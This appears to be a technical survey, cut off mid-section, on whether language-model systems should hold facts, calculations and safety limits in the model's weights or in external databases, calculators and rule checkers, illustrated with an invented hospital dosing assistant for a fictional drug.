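# Keeping verified facts, exact calculations and safety rules outside a changing language model

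## What is being separated, and why

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a text continues. AI companies train these models on very large collections of writing, and other organisations build products around them, such as assistants that answer customers, write code or help doctors. Many of these products must state true facts, calculate without error and stay within fixed limits, even as the model inside them changes every few months. One approach is to keep the facts, calculations and limits outside the model. A database holds the facts, a calculator or ordinary code does the arithmetic, and a rule checker tests the result before anyone acts on it, while the model handles the language. Researchers and engineers disagree about how much should move out of the model and how much this helps.

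### How a model answers from its weights

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any string of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) use the string "The capital of Germany is" as their example, where a well-trained model gives most of the probability to "Berlin". The program picks a token, adds it to the string and runs the computation again on the longer string. As *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the cycle, it repeats until the model predicts a stop. The probability of a whole string is the product of the steps:

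p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from the model's weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. Training does not store a list of capitals. The model produces "Berlin" because its weights together make that answer likely after those words. When the weights favour a wrong city, the model produces it by the same computation and in the same confident prose. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state or do from its trained weights, without an outside source.

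Some information cannot be in a language model's weights, such as today's exchange rate or the client list in a company's private database. This gap was the starting point for *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), which set out an early design for combining language models with other software.

### Retrieval and tool calls

Retrieval means fetching text or records from an external store and adding them to the model's input. An external store is a database, document collection or table of rules that people keep outside the model and can change without retraining the model. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, but it makes the model's output depend on the fetched material as well as on what the model learned in training.

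*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes this arrangement as separating knowledge storage from language generation. According to the guide, it can fail in two places. The search may retrieve the wrong document, and the model then writes a fluent answer from the wrong evidence. Or the search may retrieve the right document, but the model ignores it, misreads it or adds something the document does not contain. A correct final answer does not show that retrieval worked, because the fact may already have been in the model's weights.

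A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software executes and answers. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a user asks about the weather. The model starts its reply with "It is" and then writes a call to a weather function instead of the next word. Text generation pauses while a server runs the function and returns "sunny", which replaces the call in the text. The model then continues from "It is sunny" and adds "today". The server supplied the weather, and the model only requested it and continued from text that already contained the answer.

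Retrieval and tool calls overlap. Wang and colleagues count a retriever as one tool among many, alongside calculators and programs that send email. In practice, the two differ in what triggers them. In the simplest kind of retrieval, the surrounding software fetches documents for every question, whatever the model does. A tool call happens only if the model writes it, and the model must also supply the arguments, which are the values the tool works on. Karpas and colleagues used arithmetic questions in ordinary English to test this step. A calculator did all the arithmetic, so every remaining error came from giving it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

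### A dosing assistant

In an invented example, a hospital runs an assistant, built on a language model, that advises doctors on doses of a fictional drug called tarvoxil. The kidneys clear tarvoxil from the blood, so a patient with weak kidneys needs less of it. When a doctor asks what dose a particular patient should have, the reply depends on four kinds of content.

| Kind of content | In the dosing case | A typical way for it to go wrong |
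|---|---|---|
| Fact | The threshold on the drug's label: the level of kidney function below which the dose should come down | The manufacturer revises the label and the assistant still gives the old threshold |
| Calculation | The patient's kidney function, estimated from a blood test, age and sex | A slip in the arithmetic, an outdated formula or a wrong input |
| Constraint | The maximum dose | The assistant recommends more than the maximum |
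| Judgement | What the notes say about the patient | The assistant misses a remark that the patient was badly dehydrated on the day of the blood test |

The maximum dose is also a fact printed on the label, but it becomes a constraint because of how the system uses it. The threshold helps determine the answer, whereas the maximum should block any answer that exceeds it, however the system reached that answer.

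The judgement is the hardest of the four to move out of the model, because no table can list every phrase a doctor might use for dehydration. A designer can still reduce it to a bounded judgement, a narrow question for the model whose answer fills one field and cannot change anything else. For example, the system could ask the model "Was the patient dehydrated when the sample was taken?" and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

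Errors can also spread from one kind of content to another. Suppose the model misses the remark about dehydration. The other three parts then work correctly but still let a wrong dose through. The calculator computes an exact figure from a blood result that misrepresents the patient's usual kidney function. Ordinary code compares that figure with the right threshold and picks the wrong dose, which the rule checker accepts because it is below the maximum.

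### Deterministic, verified and correct

Deterministic, verified and correct are different properties, though people who argue for moving work out of the model tend to praise the outside software as if it had all three together. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A verified value is one that somebody has checked against a named source, test or proof by a stated procedure. A correct value matches the world, so a figure for a patient's kidney function is correct if the kidneys actually work that well.

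Microsoft Excel has wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year for decades. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the mistake came from Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet, and Excel adopted it so that users could move worksheets between the two. The error is deterministic, so Excel's WEEKDAY function returns the same wrong day every time for a given date before 1 March 1900. Microsoft has chosen not to fix it because doing so would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day.

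Language models are usually not deterministic, for two reasons. The first is deliberate randomness. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the program normally picks the next token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, which should give the same answer each time.

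In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, and the second reason is how vendors run the models. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an explanation by He and collaborators at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up its numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which sometimes gives a different token the highest score. *GYROval* (2026) reports that when the company ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different completions. With arithmetic routines that do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 were identical. Engineers who control the server can therefore make a model deterministic, though *GYROval* estimates that this reduces the server's throughput by roughly a third. A deterministic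 model that has learned the wrong threshold for tarvoxil would still repeat that error on every run.

A step moved out of the model is not necessarily deterministic either. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested a chain of software that reads documents and records an assessment. On default settings, three steps outside the language model varied between runs: turning scanned pages into text and, within the search, converting text into numerical vectors and finding approximate matches between those vectors. A hospital assistant that retrieves drug labels would probably use several of these steps.

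Conversely, a process can vary and still give acceptable results. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) gives the example of regulated software development, where a model may write a different patch on each run. This variation is harmless as long as every patch must pass the required checks before anyone adopts it. Likewise, two replies to the doctor could be worded completely differently and still give the same correct dose.

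Verification can fail when the reference used for checking is wrong. MedCalc-Bench, a set of test questions that measures how well language models carry out medical calculations, takes its answer key from its own calculator programs. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audited those programs and fixed more than 20 errors. For example, the program for CKD-EPI 2021, a standard formula for kidney function, used a coefficient of 0.7 for men instead of 0.9, so a model that applied the formula correctly could have been marked wrong. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for a benchmark of 55 clinical calculators, where matching a calculator's output validates neither the program nor the formula. A preliminary check against the medical literature flagged 16 of the 55 over their version, use or coefficients, and current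 guidelines had already replaced four of those. Calling a value "verified" therefore means little without a record of what it was checked against and when.

A correct calculator can also give misleading results for years if it receives the wrong data. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and many British family doctors used it through record software made by TPP. In April 2016, TPP found errors in how its software matched codes in the medical record to the calculator's fields. An incident notice published in Pulse, a publication for British family doctors, warned that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate if the software had filled in the fields. Scores were unaffected if a doctor had cleared the fields and typed in the data by hand. The MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, said that some patients might have received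 scores that were too high or too low, but rated the overall risk to patients as low. In the dosing assistant, a language model that reads the notes and fills in the calculator's fields would do the same job as TPP's faulty code matching.

### What keeps changing

A model update is any replacement or retraining of the model inside a system that otherwise stays the same. The most visible kind is a vendor replacing one model with another. In November 2026 OpenAI listed the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026 and recommended gpt-6.1-sol as its replacement. A hospital that adopted that version of GPT-5 at release could have used it for about sixteen months. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice.

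Vendors can also change a model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists this among the reasons identical requests get different answers over time. Badagi and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that follows an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first for months, then sometimes fails to follow it after an unannounced update. Nobody notices for weeks because nothing crashes. The example is hypothetical, and Thoughtworks sells engineering services to companies with this kind of problem, but the same failure could happen whenever a vendor adjusts a model on its own servers.

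Organisations change models through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task. The hospital might fine-tune a model on past dosing advice from its own pharmacists. The new behaviour is stored in that model's weights and is lost when the model is retired. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as the model underneath. Adding a second task later risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model could do before. Karpas and colleagues cite this problem and conclude that adding a task means retraining on the entire set of tasks. In continued training, a developer trains an existing model on a large body of newer text to update its general knowledge, which also alters the weights that hold everything else.

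Changing the prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question, can change a model's answers without changing its weights. Badagi and colleagues treat a prompt as a specification and the model as its interpreter, so a change to either can alter the result. They advise teams to test a new model with the old prompt before revising the prompt, because a team that changes both at once cannot tell which change broke a previously correct answer.

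None of these events changes tarvoxil's label. The simplest argument for keeping the threshold in a table is that it then needs attention only when the manufacturer revises the label. A threshold stored in the model's weights has to be learned and tested again each time the vendor or the hospital changes the model.

### Where the views part

One view is that knowledge belongs mainly in the weights, where the model can combine it freely with everything else it has learned. A second is that the model should look facts up. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) call these options in-weight and in-tool learning and argue for the second. A third view is that tools should do exact calculations. Karpas and colleagues proposed a router that sends each request to the model, a calculator or a database, whichever suits it best.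 A fourth view goes further and has ordinary software control the output, while the model fills in a bounded part of it.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built a system of this last kind to modernise thousands of its code repositories. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) report that the dividing line between model and code moved during the project, as they replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the newer Opus 4.6. They relaxed some of the code that had compensated for the older model's unreliable analysis. They had already moved the classification of software packages from the model to a fixed registry, because the model could put the same package in different classes on different runs. Ordinary code checked the finished work throughout. Their experience suggests that designers may need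 to revise the boundary during a project.

The views differ on four questions, which the dosing case illustrates. The first is whether facts can be separated from reasoning at all, since a model that has learned nothing about kidneys may make poor use of a label that mentions them. The second is whether the model uses what it is given, or repeats an old threshold from its weights even when the new one is in its input. The third is what still works when the model changes, since the prompt that got the old model to consult the table of thresholds may fail with the new one, even though the table itself will remain usable. The fourth is who keeps the outside store correct. When the manufacturer revises the label, someone at the hospital has to notice and update the table before the next doctor asks.

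## The case for keeping knowledge in the weights

A model that answers from its weights needs no other system. The hospital in the dosing example would not have to build an index of drug labels or depend on a search service that might be down during a consultation. The model predicts each token of its reply in a single run of its computation, called a forward pass, which already uses whatever the model learned about tarvoxil in training. Retrieval would add a delay before the answer.

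The greater advantage is that a model can use facts nobody thought to look up. Suppose the doctor mentions that the patient has been taking ibuprofen for two weeks. Ibuprofen can reduce kidney function, so it may lower the safe dose of tarvoxil. If the designer wrote a lookup only for tarvoxil's threshold, the lookup returns the right threshold and the danger goes unnoticed. A model that learned about both drugs can connect them, even though no one planned for the combination. A model can also write its own search queries, but to search for ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys, its weights must already contain some link between the two.

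### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of this view can also cite Sutton (2019), who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off and larger-scale search or learning overtook it. In a smaller example, a newer model let Bloomberg's engineers relax code that had compensated for the old one.

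The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved elsewhere in these systems rather than disappeared. His main example was the convolutional network, the kind of program behind the breakthrough in image labelling. Its designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and a network that had to learn this would need far more computation. People also choose the network's structure and label its training images, which Brooks counted as building in knowledge too. He wanted researchers to compare the total cost of each solution, including human work and electricity. He expected computing costs to make Sutton's approach impractical, and that prediction has held up poorly, but his advice to count all the costs still applies to a hospital choosing between a table and repeated retraining.

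Sutton was criticizing attempts to program how people think into AI systems. A hand-written list of phrases that suggest dehydration is such an attempt, and a better model may well make it redundant. Tarvoxil's threshold is a different kind of information, a number that the manufacturer sets and can change. Sutton also wanted AI systems to discover things as people do, rather than be filled with what people had already discovered. That objection applies about as much to facts stored in the weights as to facts stored in a table. His argument therefore supports leaving judgement to the model more than it supports keeping the threshold in the weights.

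### How the weights hold a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer revises. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately.

Many researchers think the feed-forward networks act as a key-value memory, a view summarised in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). A network's first set of weights responds to a pattern in the vector (the key), and the second set adds the information that training has associated with that pattern (the value). Experimenters have found units tied to particular facts and have traced recall to particular layers, which supports this account.

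A language model needs several layers to recognise even a familiar name. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an analysis of how one model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the vector at "Wales" represents a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth layer it represents a royal title for women, and it represents Diana herself only at the sixth.

### How many facts fit

A simple counting argument limits what any model can store. In the version that *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives, a model has W weights of b bits each, so it has at most 2^(bW) different settings. If K questions can each have any of V answers, there are V^K possible sets of facts. A model that could store any of those sets must have at least as many settings as there are sets:

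2^(bW) ≥ V^K, and therefore W ≥ K · log₂V / b

For a million questions with 1,024 possible answers each, the weights must hold at least ten million bits.

Training might fall far short of that limit, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and three other attributes. Because they chose these details at random, they could calculate how many bits a model needed to store to reach its level of accuracy. Well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

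That figure assumes the model meets each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 exposures, but only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. Compressing the trained model to 8 bits per weight did not reduce capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Because training text rarely mentions it, a drug such as tarvoxil could be missing from a model with ample total capacity.

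Later estimates range widely. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach with random labels and a different family of models, and estimated about 0.8. The number seems to depend heavily on the set-up, but in both experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

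Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues dispute that proportion in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026). They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier teams and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The width they needed (the length of the model's vectors) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

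The result is less striking once all the weights are counted. A transformer has an embedding table, which holds one learned vector for every token, and in these experiments the table grew with the number of facts. The logarithmic rule applies to the width of the vectors, not the number of rows in the table, so the counting limit still applies. The largest set had 49,920 facts, and nobody has shown that the rule holds for models of commercial size.

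Real models also seem to need more parameters to hold more rare facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. Li works alone at a company, Pine AI, and his method can misjudge a single model's size by a factor of three. If the trend holds, when a vendor replaces a large model with a smaller one of equal reasoning ability, the new model will probably hold fewer rare facts. Houliston and colleagues prove that this limit does not apply to a model that looks facts up.

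### Reasoning as an aid to recall

A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to a name or date and checked whether it could supply the missing detail. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may know that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. A fact counted as known only if the model usually got all four questions right.

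By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Across the 13 models in the study, reasoning, meaning text that a model writes for itself before it answers, recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The models had most trouble with obscure facts and reverse questions. Li's results suggest that models still lack the capacity to store facts more obscure than these. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia as training text, so the fact that models store nearly all of its facts is weak evidence that they would store those in a hospital's own documents.

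Reasoning can help a language model answer even a question that has no steps to work through, such as who the tenth king of Nepal was. In *Thinking to recall*, a Google Research post from June, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) attribute this to the extra tokens, which give the model more computation, and to related facts, which prime it to produce the right one.

The evidence comes from experiments in *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026). They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning on or off, so the weights stayed the same in both conditions. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates. The team sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.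 A high pass@k at large k means the model can produce the answer, even if it seldom does so on the first try. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gain was no larger for questions that needed several steps than for simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a firm comparison.

To isolate the effect of computation, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Each extra token adds a forward pass, even when the words carry no information. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that length mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased up to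 about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

The filler never matched real reasoning over the full range of k, so the content of the reasoning must also have mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. Even with reasoning switched off, the list helped more than meaningless text of similar length. In the Nepal example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king when it answered directly, but named the right one after listing the first nine.

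The model produces these priming facts itself, so some are false. The team checked them using a checker with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, against 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when the team compared traces for the same question. Keeping only traces whose facts the checker had confirmed raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. That gain did not come from the weights alone, because the checker needed the web.

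Training may help a model recall more of the knowledge in its weights without an external source. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps recall, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can improve their recall.

Reasoning reduces some of the speed advantage of keeping knowledge in the weights, since 2,048 extra tokens require 2,048 more forward passes. Even with the checker's help, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than a third of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly. Both Google teams tested the models without search, so their scores do not show how much search would help. Li cites an older comparison by Mallen and colleagues (2023), in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that the model failed to recall.

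### A lookup table inside the model

Another way to improve recall is to reduce the computation it requires. Cheng and colleagues, who work at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, argue that transformers waste layers on rebuilding familiar names such as Diana's. Their module, Engram, lets the model look them up in a large table instead. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", into row numbers in the table. Each row holds a vector. A gate then compares the retrieved vectors with the model's current state and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1, so that it can suppress a match that does not suit the context. The model adds the result to its state.

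Although this resembles retrieval, training sets the values in the table's rows along with the other weights, so the contents are still parametric knowledge. A pharmacist could not open the table and read tarvoxil's threshold.

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their feed-forward networks for any one token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used the same number of parameters per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. In one model, an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the feed-forward networks.

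| Test | What it mainly measures | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall of trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts, many of them obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The table helped reasoning more than it helped plain recall. Cheng and colleagues think it frees the early layers for other work, and they found that the fifth layer of the Engram model was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the other model. When they switched off the table after training, scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93%. This suggests that the model stored most of the facts in the table, although some of the drop may have come from suddenly removing a part the model had always trained with.

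The design has since reached commercial models. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash in September, with 552 billion parameters in its main network. According to the company Helix, the model also has 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules.

### Changing a fact in the weights

When the manufacturer revises tarvoxil's label, someone has to get the new threshold into the model. Continued training on newer text is the most thorough method, but a single revised label would be a tiny part of that text, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that a few exposures would not be enough. Fine-tuning on the new fact takes less compute. But Calderon and colleagues, drawing on work from 2023 and 2024 by Gekhman and others, regard such later training mainly as a way to help a model use facts it already holds. They look to the original training to add missing facts. Li cites a finding by Chen and colleagues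 (2025) that models lose some stored facts over successive stages of fine-tuning.

Direct knowledge editing tries to change one fact and leave the rest alone. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, describe the usual procedure. The editor picks a feed-forward network that takes part in recalling the fact and looks at its output for the last token of the subject's name, here "tarvoxil". With all the weights frozen, it searches for a small change δ to that output that makes the model give the new threshold. It then changes the network's weight matrix W by an amount ΔW so that the network produces the new output by itself:

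(W + ΔW) · k ≈ v + δ

Here k is the input to that matrix and v is its old output. The model uses the same matrix to recall many other facts, so the change can alter them too.

Engram allows narrower edits, because a row affects the model only when a phrase that uses it appears. But phrases can share rows, and the same fact worded differently may use different rows. Cai and colleagues therefore had the model rephrase each fact several ways and looked for one change that worked for all the wordings. They then spread that change over the rows involved, penalizing changes more heavily in rows used by short or common phrases. They tested the method on CounterFact, a standard test of editing, against ordinary fine-tuning and MoEEdit, another editing method.

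| CounterFact results | New fact, wording used for the edit | New fact, other wordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new facts but roughly halved its score on unrelated ones. For the hospital, correcting the facts about tarvoxil this way could corrupt the advice on another drug. EngramEdit avoided most of this damage on CounterFact. But on a second test, ZsRE, it lowered the score on unrelated facts from 41.6% to 38.3%, while fine-tuning raised it to 43.1%. EngramEdit also helped the model reason with the new facts. When the model reasoned step by step on questions that combine several facts, it was nearly three times as accurate with EngramEdit as with the best competing method.

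Even a clean edit has drawbacks for the hospital. The edited weights do not record which version of the label the threshold came from or who approved the change. The hospital also needs access to the weights to make the edit, and vendors of closed models do not provide it.

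## The case for looking facts up

A store outside the model has neither drawback, because the hospital can edit it directly and record the source of everything in it. When a doctor asks about tarvoxil, the system can fetch either a passage of text or a single value.

### Retrieving passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a collection of documents for a language model to use when it writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They accepted that a language model stores facts in its weights, but argued that it has only a limited ability to access them and use them precisely. They joined a retriever, which searches the documents, to a model that writes text, and fine-tuned the system on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. One version used the same passages for the whole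 answer, while the other could use different passages for each token. RAG achieved the best results at the time on three sets of general-knowledge questions, and its writing was more specific, diverse and factual than that of a comparable model without retrieval.

A simpler form of RAG needs no training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe one they built to compare with their own method. They split English Wikipedia into 100-word passages. For each question, a search program ranks the passages by how well their words match the question. The software then inserts the four highest-ranked passages before the question, with an instruction to answer from them, and the model continues the text. Other systems compare numerical vectors instead of words.

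RAG suits knowledge that comes as prose. A drug label might include an instruction to halve the dose for patients with weak kidneys unless they are on dialysis, and a retrieved passage keeps that exception next to the rule. A hospital can add a new drug by adding a document.

The search can still fetch a passage that looks relevant but isn't. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked a RAG system who was originally cast as Indiana Jones. It found passages that contained both "Indiana Jones" and "originally was cast", but they concerned the actor Paul Picerni and a different role. The model answered "Paul Picerni" instead of Tom Selleck. The model can also add details that are not in the passages. When Zhao and colleagues asked a small Llama 3.2 model for a biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan, it copied his birth date correctly from the passages but added a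 birthplace, Busan, that they did not mention.

Retrieval also takes time. Lu and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds to the first token without retrieval and 135 milliseconds with it, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The search has to finish first, and the model then has to process the extra passages.

### Looking up a single value

A structured lookup asks the store for one value. The store holds facts of the form

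(entity, attribute) → value

so one row might link tarvoxil and its kidney threshold to a number. In an example from Houliston and colleagues, a user asks where Thierry de Sienne was born. The model writes the query "FIND birthplace FOR Thierry de Sienne", the database returns "Germany", and the model puts that into a sentence.

A lookup table suits exact values that change. The model does not have to find the number in a paragraph, and a pharmacist can correct it by changing one row. If the row is missing, an exact lookup returns an error that the surrounding software can detect, whereas a passage search nearly always returns some text, even when the fact is missing. But a single value has no room for an exception, such as one for dialysis patients, unless the designer gave the exception its own field.

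Many organisations already have such a table, and *KARLA* (June 2026) presents a method for them. It generates training examples from the user's own knowledge base, so that the model learns to answer from that source. The paper contrasts this with KBLaM, an earlier method that converts the whole knowledge base into vectors and makes the model attend to all of them for every question. KBLaM allows updates without retraining but is practical only for small knowledge bases.

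### What it costs to memorise a fact

Houliston and colleagues give the most formal argument for lookup. They treat each fact as a name, an attribute and a value, and ask how large a model must be to give the right value for every name and attribute. Using the counting argument from the previous section, they prove that a model without outside help needs at least this many parameters:

P ≥ (|N| / b) · Σ log₂|Vₐ|, summed over every attribute a in A

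P is the number of parameters, and b is the number of bits each one holds. N is the set of names, A is the set of attributes, and Vₐ is the set of values that attribute a can take. Bars around a set mean the number of items in it, so picking one value for attribute a takes log₂|Vₐ| bits. The bound assumes that any combination of values is possible, so that no fact helps to predict another.

Their experiments used invented people with four attributes, which gives the following cost per person:

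| Attribute | Possible values | Bits (log₂ of that number) |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.81 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.04 |
| Current address | 213 | 7.73 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.64 |
| All four | | 31.22 |

Each person therefore takes about 31.2 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a rate of 2 bits per parameter, which works out to 15.6 parameters per person, or 3.9 per fact.

To compare this with real training, the team trained two-layer transformers from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. For each number of facts, they looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them. The required size grew roughly linearly, by 8.14 parameters for each extra fact. That is about twice the estimate of 3.9, which is unsurprising because the estimate is a minimum that training may not reach. Growth was slower than linear for small sets of facts, and the team does not explain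 why.

The value of 2 bits comes from measurement, not from the proof. If b is instead 16 bits, which developers often use to store a weight, the proven minimum falls to about half a parameter per fact.

Even at the measured rate of 8.14 parameters per fact, a hospital's list of 5,000 drugs with 20 facts each would need only about 800,000 parameters, while a small commercial model has several billion. The bound matters for a model meant to hold every rare fact in the world. For the hospital, the stronger reasons to use a table are that updating the weights takes work and that new facts can damage what the weights already hold.

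### A transformer that can query any database

Houliston and colleagues also prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about an unlimited number of facts, provided it can query a correct database. The length of its vectors grows in proportion to |A|, the number of attributes, and its number of parameters grows with |A|². Neither depends on the number of names or values. The model would therefore need to grow to handle a new kind of question, but not a new drug in the table.

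They prove this by designing the network by hand. For the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", it works as follows:

1. The first layer works out the position of every token and marks the question mark.
2. The second and third layers recognise the opening "Where was" and record that the question is about a birthplace.
3. The fourth layer works out the length of the name. It takes the distance from the opening to the question mark and subtracts the length of the ending, "born?".
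4. The network writes the fixed part of the query, "FIND birthplace FOR".
5. The fifth, sixth and seventh layers find the name in the question and copy it into the query, one token at a time.
6. The eighth layer ends the query, and the database returns "Germany".
7. The network copies the value into its answer in much the same way.

This procedure does not require the network to have encountered Thierry de Sienne before, only to recognise the form of the question and copy.

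The proof assumes that every question follows a fixed template, with opening words specific to the attribute being asked about and a single question mark at the end. A doctor who writes "tarvoxil ok w/ eGFR 38?" isn't following such a template. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

In a second experiment, the team therefore trained the same kind of small transformer to write queries to a real database. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models memorised the answers instead, and the number of parameters they needed grew with the number of facts. Beyond about 1,000 facts, that number stopped growing. The team then tested the models on new databases. Models trained on fewer facts scored worse than a program that gives the same answer to every question, while the accuracy of models trained on more facts remained stable. With enough different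 examples, it was apparently easier to learn the general rule for writing a query than to learn the answers.

The figure of 1,000 is specific to these tiny models, but the effect could matter in practice. If a hospital trained a model on a table of a few hundred drugs, the model might memorize the table instead of learning to look drugs up in it, and nobody would notice until a drug's label changed.

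### Adding facts to a trained model

Most organisations start from a model that someone else has trained. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned six such models, ranging from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 facts about invented people. They trained one set of models to memorise the facts and another to query a database, continuing until each model answered at least 95% of the questions correctly.

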